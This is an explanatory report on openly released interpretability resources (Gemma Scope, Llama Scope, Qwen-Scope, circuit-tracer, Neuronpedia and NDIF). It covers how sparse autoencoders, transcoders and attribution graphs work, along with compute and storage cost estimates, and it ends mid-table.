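# Openly released feature dictionaries and circuit-tracing tools as shared research infrastructure

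## What feature dictionaries, attribution graphs and remote execution are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers a neural network computes internally lead to its outputs. For language models, much of this work depends on feature dictionaries, which are auxiliary networks that split the model's internal numbers into parts a person can understand. Training a full set for one model takes so much computing that few groups outside industry have tried. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Fudan University, Alibaba and others have released theirs for anyone to download. Other groups have built free tools that use the dictionaries and set up free servers for experiments on the internals of models too big for most laboratories to run.

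Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it outputs "Austin". The model may have first identified the state as Texas and then identified its capital, or it may have just used a learned association between the two cities. The output is the same either way. To find out which happened, the researcher needs a copy of the model whose internals can be inspected, a machine that can run it, and a way to find "Texas" among thousands of numbers. The researcher also needs a way to test whether the representation of Texas contributed to the answer, since it could be present without affecting it.

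### Why neurons were hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at one token position. Both kinds add their results to the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers affect all later ones. An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token.

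Neurons, the single units inside an MLP layer, are the obvious things to read, but most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to reading neurons, but it may be less of an obstacle than people thought. *Circuit Tracing* reports that its own method yields useful insights with plain neurons, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

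In a toy example of superposition, a model's activations have only two numbers but represent three concepts as directions: Texas as (1, 0), capital city as (0, 1) and basketball as (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, Texas gives the activation (5, 0) and basketball gives (3, 4). Someone watching only the first number can't tell which of these two is present, because it rises for both.

### Sparse autoencoders

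A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from them. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

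Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero; in Gemma Scope it is JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged above a learned threshold and replaces it with zero below. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the features that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Designs differ mainly in how they keep that count low. The earliest SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths, while He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, kept only the K strongest features during training.

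Suppose the encoder in the toy model multiplies the activation by each of the three directions, with a threshold of 4.5 and no bias terms. The activation (3, 4) scores 3 for Texas, 4 for capital city and 5 for basketball. Only basketball clears the threshold, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly, at a loss of $\lambda$. Texas at strength 3 plus capital city at strength 4 would also give (3, 4), but with two active features the loss is $2\lambda$, so training favours the basketball reading. That reading can be wrong. If the text involved Texas at strength 3 and capital city at strength 4, the SAE would still activate only the basketball feature. The method relies on few concepts being active at once. He and colleagues list this among the assumptions of the superposition hypothesis and note that counterexamples exist.

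Real dictionaries are much wider. The activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, and He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features on them. Training doesn't give the features meanings, so somebody has to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which each feature is strongest, and write a label or have a language model write one. Because the label may be wrong, Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for the concept in the model. Most other groups use "feature" for both.

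### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how the MLP layer produced it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs.

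Transcoders have an advantage over SAEs when a researcher wants to connect features in different layers. An MLP is nonlinear, so the influence of one SAE feature on another is hard to isolate when it passes through the MLP. A transcoder bypasses the MLP, so if the attention patterns are held fixed, one transcoder feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple multiplication, and the researcher can add these effects up.

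Two variants matter for the public releases. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the extra path handles the nearly linear part of what an MLP does, and the features cover the rest.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with concepts that the model spreads over several layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer $\ell$ the prediction is

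$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. What would otherwise be a chain of near-identical features, one per layer, can then be a single feature, and the resulting diagrams are shorter. The price is the number of decoder matrices. A model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, needs 26 of them for ordinary transcoders and 351 for a CLT. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

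### Attribution graphs and interventions

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one predicted token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active along the way and the candidate outputs. Each arrow between two nodes shows how much the first directly added to the second. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made a graph for the Dallas question on Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. After labelling the features by hand, they found a group for Texas between the Dallas token and the answer. The graph for the same question about Oakland had a group for California.

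The graph also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. The errors can be large. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their biggest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. On a single prompt the error nodes make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them, so a path that runs through one is a gap in the explanation. Another gap is that the standard graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps, and these gaps justify the qualifier. Since April 2026 Neuronpedia has also offered graphs with attention features, built by Fudan's OpenMOSS team, though *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing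 w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced them for just one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Because the dictionary only approximates the model, a graph is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing an internal value while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. Before the change, Austin was the top answer with a probability of 44%. Afterwards, Sacramento was the top answer at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. This is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence of how much they contribute when the model runs without intervention, since multipliers of that size push the model well outside its normal range.

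Steering is an intervention meant to direct the output. In the same paper, Hanna and colleagues gave the model the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. When they suppressed the features for Spanish during generation, the model continued in English.

### Remote execution and open weights

All of this requires running the model, and the biggest open models need many graphics processors just to hold their weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. With remote execution, the researcher writes experiment code on an ordinary computer and sends it to a machine that already has the model in memory. The code runs between the model's own steps, and only the requested values come back. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the main public system. NNsight is the software library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the service that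 runs the code. In the paper's example, a few lines of code set three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, and the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie".

Remote execution supplies the machine but not a dictionary, so a researcher who wants to read features still needs to get one elsewhere. Neuronpedia hosts both the model and the dictionary, but users are limited to the operations the site provides, such as searching, steering and drawing graphs.

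Neither kind of service can work with a model whose weights are secret unless the owner cooperates. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users send inputs and receive outputs but not observe or alter the computation between them. Outsiders can't train a dictionary for a closed model because training takes billions of the model's activations. A leaked or published dictionary wouldn't help them much either, because they would have no activations to apply it to. Ameisen and colleagues could trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work at Anthropic, while outside researchers work on open-weight models.

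### Who pays for what

Studying a model with a feature dictionary has a fixed cost and a marginal cost. The fixed cost, mainly for training and labelling the dictionary, must be paid once per model before any study can start. The marginal cost is the cost of each further study or prompt once the dictionary exists. Suppose the fixed cost is $F$, the marginal cost is $m$, and $N$ groups each do one study. If they work separately, each group pays $F + m$. If they share a dictionary, the average falls to $F/N + m$, and if a company has already paid $F$, each group pays only $m$.

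Building a feature dictionary can take far more computing than using one to draw an attribution graph. Creating Gemma Scope took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3, whereas Hanna and colleagues' software can draw a graph for Gemma 2 2B on a free Google Colab machine. Somebody still has to label and group the features in each graph, a process that Hanna and colleagues call highly manual.

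A released dictionary saves a group from training its own only if it fits the group's model and tools. Each dictionary is made for one model, and often for one version of it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's release, covers seven Qwen models, six of them base versions, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this focus on base models as one reason for training another set, on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Qwen-Scope also has SAEs on the residual stream but no transcoders, and circuit-tracer, the software of Hanna and colleagues, needs a transcoder for every MLP layer. In January 2026 Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could work with any model in the widely used Transformers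 library, but users who pick a model without public transcoders still have to train their own.

The package page of *circuit-tracer* lists the models with transcoders ready to load. There are fewer options for larger models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and NDIF's *Get Started* adds smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models, all open to anyone with a free key. The table gives the main releases and services as of December 2026.

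| Name | Who runs it | Models covered | What the user gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | SAEs at three places per layer; transcoders for 2B | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer; CLTs for 270M and 1B | McDougall and colleagues |
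| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B base | 256 dictionaries, including transcoders, over all 32 layers | He and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual-stream SAEs for every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Goodfire SAEs | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs to download | Goodfire |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic Fellows, with Decode Research | Ready transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 up to 14B, GPT-OSS 20B | Free software for attribution graphs and interventions | *circuit-tracer* |
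| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | 43 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash; functions vary by model | Labelled features, search, steering and graphs in a browser or by API | Neuronpedia |
| NDIF | Northeastern University, on a US national computing cluster | Open models up to Llama 3.1 405B | Free remote execution, for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator | NDIF |

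People disagree about how much this changes. The most optimistic think a group with a laptop can now do most of what used to take a cluster, so the releases largely replace the need for its own compute. Others think the releases replace only part of that need, because a new model, a new kind of dictionary or a long series of experiments still requires hardware that the group controls. Some worry more about the direction of research than the amount. They expect that if only a few models come with ready-made dictionaries and tools, researchers will study those models, whether or not they are the ones that most need studying.

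## The case for training a dictionary once and sharing it

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because they thought the compute needed to train dictionaries was holding back research outside industry. Older methods of studying a model's internals need little compute. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off an activation, and a steering vector is a direction that a researcher can compute from a few contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn the dictionaries, need much more compute and are harder to train well, which limited what outside groups could attempt.

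Researchers had usually trained SAEs on only one layer of bigger models, and some of the largest dictionaries were trained on closed models. He et al. list Anthropic's dictionary for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and OpenAI's for one late layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million.

A dictionary for a single layer is enough to answer some questions, but not to trace a circuit. A researcher studying the Dallas prompt might find a Texas feature in that layer, but couldn't see which earlier features produced it or which later ones it affected. Lieberum and colleagues therefore argue that circuit analysis needs SAEs on every layer and sublayer.

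He et al. want to save other groups from training the same SAEs again. They also hope that public dictionaries will become a "common language" for the field. Two groups that cite the same numbered feature in the same dictionary are referring to the same direction in the model. If they train their own dictionaries, they may end up with different features and then have to work out whether their findings match.

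### What each suite contains

The core of Gemma Scope is a set of 408 SAEs for two models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer, using two widths (numbers of features) per model. Including wider SAEs at a few layers, with up to a million features each, the release has more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap.

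The team also trained each SAE at several levels of sparsity, bringing the release to more than 2,000 SAEs. Researchers have no agreed measure of the best balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, so the variants let users choose. The team trained the narrowest SAEs, with about 16,000 features, on 4 billion tokens of text, the million-feature ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

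Llama Scope covers one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with similar thoroughness. It includes 256 dictionaries, trained at two widths and at four places in each of the model's 32 layers (the same three, plus a transcoder). Llama Scope used text from SlimPajama, a public dataset, while Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope used text from the companies' private pretraining data. An outside group can therefore train another dictionary on the same text for Llama Scope, but not for the other two.

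Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, ten models in total. Every layer has SAEs at the same three places, as well as transcoders with and without the skip path, at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Four layers in each model also have SAEs with up to a million features, and a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on all four layers together. For the instruction-tuned models, the team further trained the base model's finished SAEs on chats, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from Gemma itself. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the release as a tool for the community. By then, the team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

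The CLTs cover only the two smallest models, probably because the arithmetic and the number of parameters in a straightforward implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so a CLT for it would need 1,953 decoder matrices. McDougall and colleagues skipped features that were zero, which made the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grew with the square, so they had to split the parameters across many chips. To shorten training, they also built each CLT from finished single-layer dictionaries, leaving out features that closely matched one already taken from an earlier layer.

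*Qwen-Scope* covers less of each layer but more kinds of model. Its seven models have 272 layers in total, and Alibaba trained two SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, 544 in all. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP weights. For these, Alibaba also trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with 16 times for the other five models.

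The Qwen team also wants developers to use the features to improve models. In one of their examples, a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength, found a Chinese-language feature near the top and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. If developers take this up, the cost of training a dictionary will be spread over more users than interpretability researchers alone.

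Sharing hasn't ended duplicate work. Two Alibaba teams trained dictionaries for the same model family at about the same time, although mostly for different versions of the models. One team produced Qwen-Scope. The other trained SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20 processors. Its paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes earlier suites as "shared research infrastructure" and Qwen-Scope as concurrent work.

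Whether a new version of a model needs its own dictionary depends on what researchers want to study. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version, and the model's predictions suffered almost as little as with SAEs trained for that version. Zhengfu He and colleagues got a similar result on Llama. When they replaced the activations at layer 15 with reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one. They caution that the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAEs suit the instruction-tuned model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

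On Gemma, the results looked less favourable when measured by reconstruction error than by the effect on predictions. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Someone studying how a model refuses requests may need those chat-specific features, so the case for a second set of dictionaries is stronger for that work than it looks from loss alone.

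### What one SAE costs, and what the suite costs

Lieberum and colleagues report that, for an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, training the SAE on eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, takes 24.4 hours. The TPUv3 was already an old chip in 2024.

Counting arithmetic operations lets us compare training this SAE with training the whole suite. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses a standard rule of six operations per parameter per training token. The SAE's encoder and decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 weights, or about 940 million parameters together. Training them on 8 billion tokens therefore takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

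The same paper reports that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of that for Gemma Scope, which is at least 6.3 × 10²² operations, or about 1,400 times as many as for the single SAE.

In DeepMind's announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to run the larger teacher model. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the 9B model has 9.2 billion parameters, 8.3 billion of them outside the table that turns tokens into vectors, and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Fifteen per cent of its training compute is then between 6.0 and 6.7 × 10²² operations, depending on whether one counts the table, which agrees with the earlier figure.

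A bottom-up count also gives similar figures. The table below applies the six-operations rule to each part of the release. It assumes five sparsity levels for each combination of position and width, roughly the average for 2,000 SAEs across 400 combinations.

| Part of Gemma Scope | SAEs per sparsity level | Operations, five levels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer, 131,000 features | 126 | 2.84 × 10²² | 48% |
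| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers each, 1 million features | 6 | 1.78 × 10²² | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, every layer, 16,000 and 65,000 features | 156 | 0.64 × 10²² | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer, 16,000 features | 126 | 0.18 × 10²² | 3% |
| Everything else, including the transcoders | 43 | 0.44 × 10²² | 8% |

The total compute is 5.9 × 10²². The million-feature SAEs, at only six places in the two models, account for almost a third of it, while the whole set for Gemma 2 2B accounts for about a ninth.

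If a group rents Nvidia H100 processors and runs each at 40% of its peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the suite would take about 44,000 GPU-hours. Together AI, a cloud company, lists the H100 at $3.99 an hour on demand. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the lower price that renters were paying in mid-October. At those two prices, the suite would cost about $120,000 to $176,000.

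That estimate is probably low, because Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, which would roughly double the time on an H100. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model training run of about this size, which took 5.7 × 10²² operations and about 250,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Its processors had about a third of the H100's peak speed and mostly ran at about a fifth of their own peak, which accounts for the gap between that run and the estimate. SAEs are easier to train efficiently than a language model spread over 512 processors, because each SAE trains separately. A few hundred thousand dollars is therefore a reasonable guess for repeating Gemma Scope today.

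Salaries may well have cost more than the chips. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors and describes the training as a significant engineering challenge. A group that downloads the trained dictionaries also avoids building the software, tuning the settings and repeating failed runs.

Training the single wide SAE, by contrast, takes about 32 GPU-hours. Producing the activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 47 more, bringing the total cost to roughly $220 to $320, which a university group can afford. The claim that cost kept this research inside industry is therefore convincing for complete suites on models of this size, but much less so for a single dictionary, which some groups train on small budgets.

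### Why the activations take so much space

Training an SAE requires far more data storage than the text alone. Zhengfu He and colleagues note that text takes 2 bytes per token, while one activation of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8,000 bytes. In Gemma 2 9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each as 4 bytes. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer therefore takes 115 trillion bytes, which they round to 100 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

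The full archive for Gemma Scope was about 20 pebibytes. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

The activations also have to arrive quickly. An SAE has only two layers of weights, so each training step is short, and the chips in the example above would use 1.2 GiB of activations every second. Lieberum and colleagues set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to several jobs training SAEs on activations from the same place in the model.

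The Gemma Scope team stored Gemma's activations instead of running the model again for each sparse autoencoder (SAE), so that they could change the sparsity or retrain an SAE whenever they wanted. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, though they noted that the figures depend on the model and the infrastructure.

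Public prices allow a rough test of this. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at about 2 cents per GiB per month. Generating activations takes about two operations per parameter per token, because it needs only a forward pass. The table compares the cost of storing activations with the cost of generating them, for 8 billion tokens at one place in each Gemma 2 model. The generation costs are based on the same H100 assumptions as before and a run through all the model's layers.

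| Model | Size on disk | Storage for 10 days | Storage for 100 days | Generating once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 TiB | $450 | $4,500 | $60 to $90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 104 TiB | $700 | $7,000 | $260 to $370 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 134 TiB | $900 | $9,000 | $800 to $1,170 |

At these prices the calculation doesn't hold, because storing the 9B model's activations for ten days costs about two to three times as much as running the model again. For storage to cost a tenth as much as another run, its price would have to fall to about a twentieth of the list price for ten days of storage, and about a two-hundredth for 100 days. Storage compares even less favourably when a group trains dictionaries at many places in the model at once, because a single run produces the activations for all of them.

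Google doesn't pay its own list prices, and plain hard drives in its own buildings may be cheap enough for the claim to hold over the shorter periods. A group that rents both disks and processors should not rely on it. Google Cloud's cheaper storage classes don't help much, since they charge for each read and have a minimum storage period of 30 days or more.

Storing activations still makes sense for someone who reuses them often. Storing those from one place in Gemma 2 9B costs about $70 a day, so it saves money if it avoids a run of the model every four or five days. A team that trains ten SAEs there one after another, at a day each, would spend $700 on storage and avoid nine runs that would cost at least $2,300 in total. Lieberum and colleagues say that generating activations as needed would have been better if they had known the exact settings in advance, because all the SAEs could then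 have trained on the same stream.

Storing activations also becomes a better option relative to rerunning the model as models get larger. Disk space grows with the length of the activation, while the cost of a run grows with the number of parameters, which rises much faster. From the 2B to the 27B model, the space needed doubles, but another run costs about 13 times as much. For models much larger than Gemma 2 27B, storing activations for short periods would be cheaper than rerunning the model, even at public prices.

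For anyone outside a large company, the bigger obstacle is the size of the whole archive. Storing 20 pebibytes at Google Cloud's list price would cost about $420,000 a month, more than the rented processors in the estimate above. Storing the 110 petabytes behind Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $2 million a month.

He et al. avoided the problem by never saving the activations to disk. Their software runs Llama until a buffer in memory is full, shuffles the buffer, trains the SAE on half of it and then runs Llama again to refill it. With this method, one Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. An academic group can therefore train SAEs without Google's disk space, but training a second width at the same place in the model means generating the same activations again.

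### How far sharing divides the cost

The usual measure of the benefit of sharing is the average compute per study, $F/N + m$, where $F$ is the fixed compute, $N$ is the number of studies, and $m$ is the additional compute each study uses. With $F$ at 44,000 GPU-hours for Gemma Scope, each study's share of $F$ would be 440 GPU-hours across 100 studies and 44 across 1,000.

This is a fair description of how a cost spreads, but it's easy to read it as a measure of what sharing saved, and for that it can be badly wrong. It implies that each study would otherwise have needed the whole suite. Someone who wants to examine how Gemma 2 9B represents dates at layer 20 needs one SAE, and without Gemma Scope would have trained one SAE or done something else. That person would never have paid for the other 2,000. A better measure of the saving adds up what each study would really have spent on dictionaries,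 $s_i$, and subtracts what the suite cost:

$$\text{compute saved} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - F$$

For a study that needs one wide SAE at a middle layer, $s_i$ is about 80 GPU-hours, including activations. The suite would start to save computing after roughly 560 such studies, if each would otherwise have trained its own SAE. A circuit study that needs wide SAEs at all three places in every layer of Gemma 2 9B, at one width and one sparsity level, would take about 4,100 GPU-hours, so 11 such studies would match the computing used to train the entire suite. A group working alone would probably need several attempts to get the settings right, which would lower the number of studies needed in both cases.

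The economic case for sharing rests mostly on circuit work and other research that needs many layers, as Lieberum and colleagues argued. It is weakest for the million-feature SAEs, which took much of the compute and are useful only to people who need that much detail at a few particular layers.

The saving in compute also leaves out research that would not have happened without a shared suite. If a student without a budget does a project on Gemma Scope, $s_i$ is zero, because the student would have trained nothing, but the field gains a result. Enabling new research is closer to what the developers of these suites say they want. McDougall and colleagues credit the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on secret knowledge in models and on training safer models. Google DeepMind also says that the training programme ARENA will switch its course material to the new suite.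 This use is a benefit even though it saves no GPU-hours, since nobody would train hundreds of SAEs for a class exercise.

Using a shared dictionary can still take a lot of memory, because it has to fit alongside the model. A set of 131,000-feature SAEs covering every place in Gemma 2 9B, at one sparsity level, has 118 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that halving the precision to 16 bits does almost no harm, but even then the set takes up 237 gigabytes, about three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. The 16,000-feature set takes up about 30 gigabytes. For circuit work on Gemma 3, Google DeepMind suggests that users may prefer the narrow transcoders because the wide ones, though they give a richer analysis, can require a great deal of computation, especially on the bigger models.

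## Circuit tracing without one's own cluster: circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Turning the features of downloaded transcoders into an attribution graph requires software. When Hanna and colleagues started work on circuit-tracer, several free libraries could train feature dictionaries, but only one could find circuits of features, and nobody had used open-source software to find such circuits in a model of more than 2 billion parameters. They thought this was why many papers used dictionaries to study individual features but few assembled the features into circuits and tested them. They wanted to make circuit tracing possible for people without much technical experience or computing power.

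circuit-tracer does not train transcoders, the step that takes the most compute, so users get them from Gemma Scope or elsewhere. It calculates the graph, displays it for labelling and runs the interventions. It needs only one prompt, whereas the older library required a set of example prompts and a measure of the model's performance on them.

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as the first supported models. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it during a fellowship at Anthropic, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. The code is now in the decoderesearch repository on GitHub.

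### From a prompt to a graph

The user names a model and a set of transcoders, and circuit-tracer loads both as a "replacement model", in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. It then runs a prompt through the original model and records the active features, the attention patterns and the output of each MLP layer.

At each layer and token, the library also subtracts the transcoders' reconstruction from the real MLP output and adds the difference back as an error node, so the replacement model's output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's.

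Next, the library freezes the parts of the model that would make one feature's effect on another nonlinear. An attention head decides how much to take from each earlier token, and a normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Both the attention weights and the divisors normally depend on the activations, but the library holds them at the values they had during the run. Only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition then remain between one feature's output and another's input. Ameisen and colleagues, who devised the method, calculate the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ in this way. For a per-layer transcoder, it is

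$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J$ is the frozen model's fixed map from one place to the other. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the formula adds up the effects from every layer the feature writes to.

Suppose a Dallas feature is active at strength 2 and writes the vector (3, 1) per unit of strength. An attention head copies this output to a later token with a weight of 0.5, where another feature reads the direction (1, 0). The Dallas feature's effect on that feature is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The sum of all such effects on a feature is its total input, before a threshold determines whether it is active.

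To find these effects, the library works back from the output, starting with the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. For each token it runs a backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how a small change anywhere earlier in the network would change one chosen number. Because the frozen model is linear, a single pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier token, feature and error on that target. These effects fill one row of a table called the adjacency matrix. The library then repeats this with each active feature as the target.

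An older method switches off each active feature in turn and measures the change in the output. With $n$ active features, that takes about $n$ forward passes, which Hanna and colleagues describe as computationally demanding even for small models. A complete attribution graph also needs about $n$ backward passes, so the two methods differ less than this description suggests. Ameisen and colleagues say that the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

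Switching off a feature shows its total effect on the output, by all routes combined, but not which other features carried that effect. A backward pass from the output gives the direct effects of all the features at once, and backward passes from other features show how they connect. The early passes also show which features matter most, so the library can trace only those. In the 2026 version, Hanna and colleagues set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes and process 256 targets at a time. The Dallas prompt has 11 tokens, including a start marker. If each token has roughly a hundred active features, the figure Ameisen and colleagues give for their CLTs, the library could cover all the features in about five batches.

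Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the last step is to prune the graph. The library ignores the signs of the effects and divides each one by the total going into its target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. The influence of a route is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum over all its routes to the output. If $\bar{A}$ is the matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

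$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "Austin" gets 10 units of input, with 6 from a Texas feature, 2 from the Dallas token and 2 from errors. The Texas feature gets 5 units, with 4 from the Dallas token and 1 from an error. The Texas feature's influence on "Austin" is then 6/10, or 0.6. The Dallas token's influence is 0.2 directly and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through the Texas feature, or 0.68 in total. The remaining 0.32 comes from errors. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that starts from the prompt's tokens, here 0.68, the replacement score, and use it to judge how much of a computation the features capture.

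By default, the library keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, then the arrows that account for 98% of what remains. On one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the number of nodes from 236 to 55. Their measure of how completely the features explained the remaining nodes fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

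### Making it fit on one machine

The transcoders often take up far more memory than the model itself. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers, and its transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Their encoders and decoders together have 2 × 5,120 × 163,840 × 40 ≈ 67 billion parameters, about 4.5 times the model's 14.8 billion.

A CLT can be even more lopsided. The larger one for Gemma 2 2B has about 98,000 features per layer (Hanna and Piotrowski, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*) and 351 decoder matrices. The table gives the memory each set would need at 16 bits per parameter.

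| Model and transcoders | Model | Encoders | Decoders |
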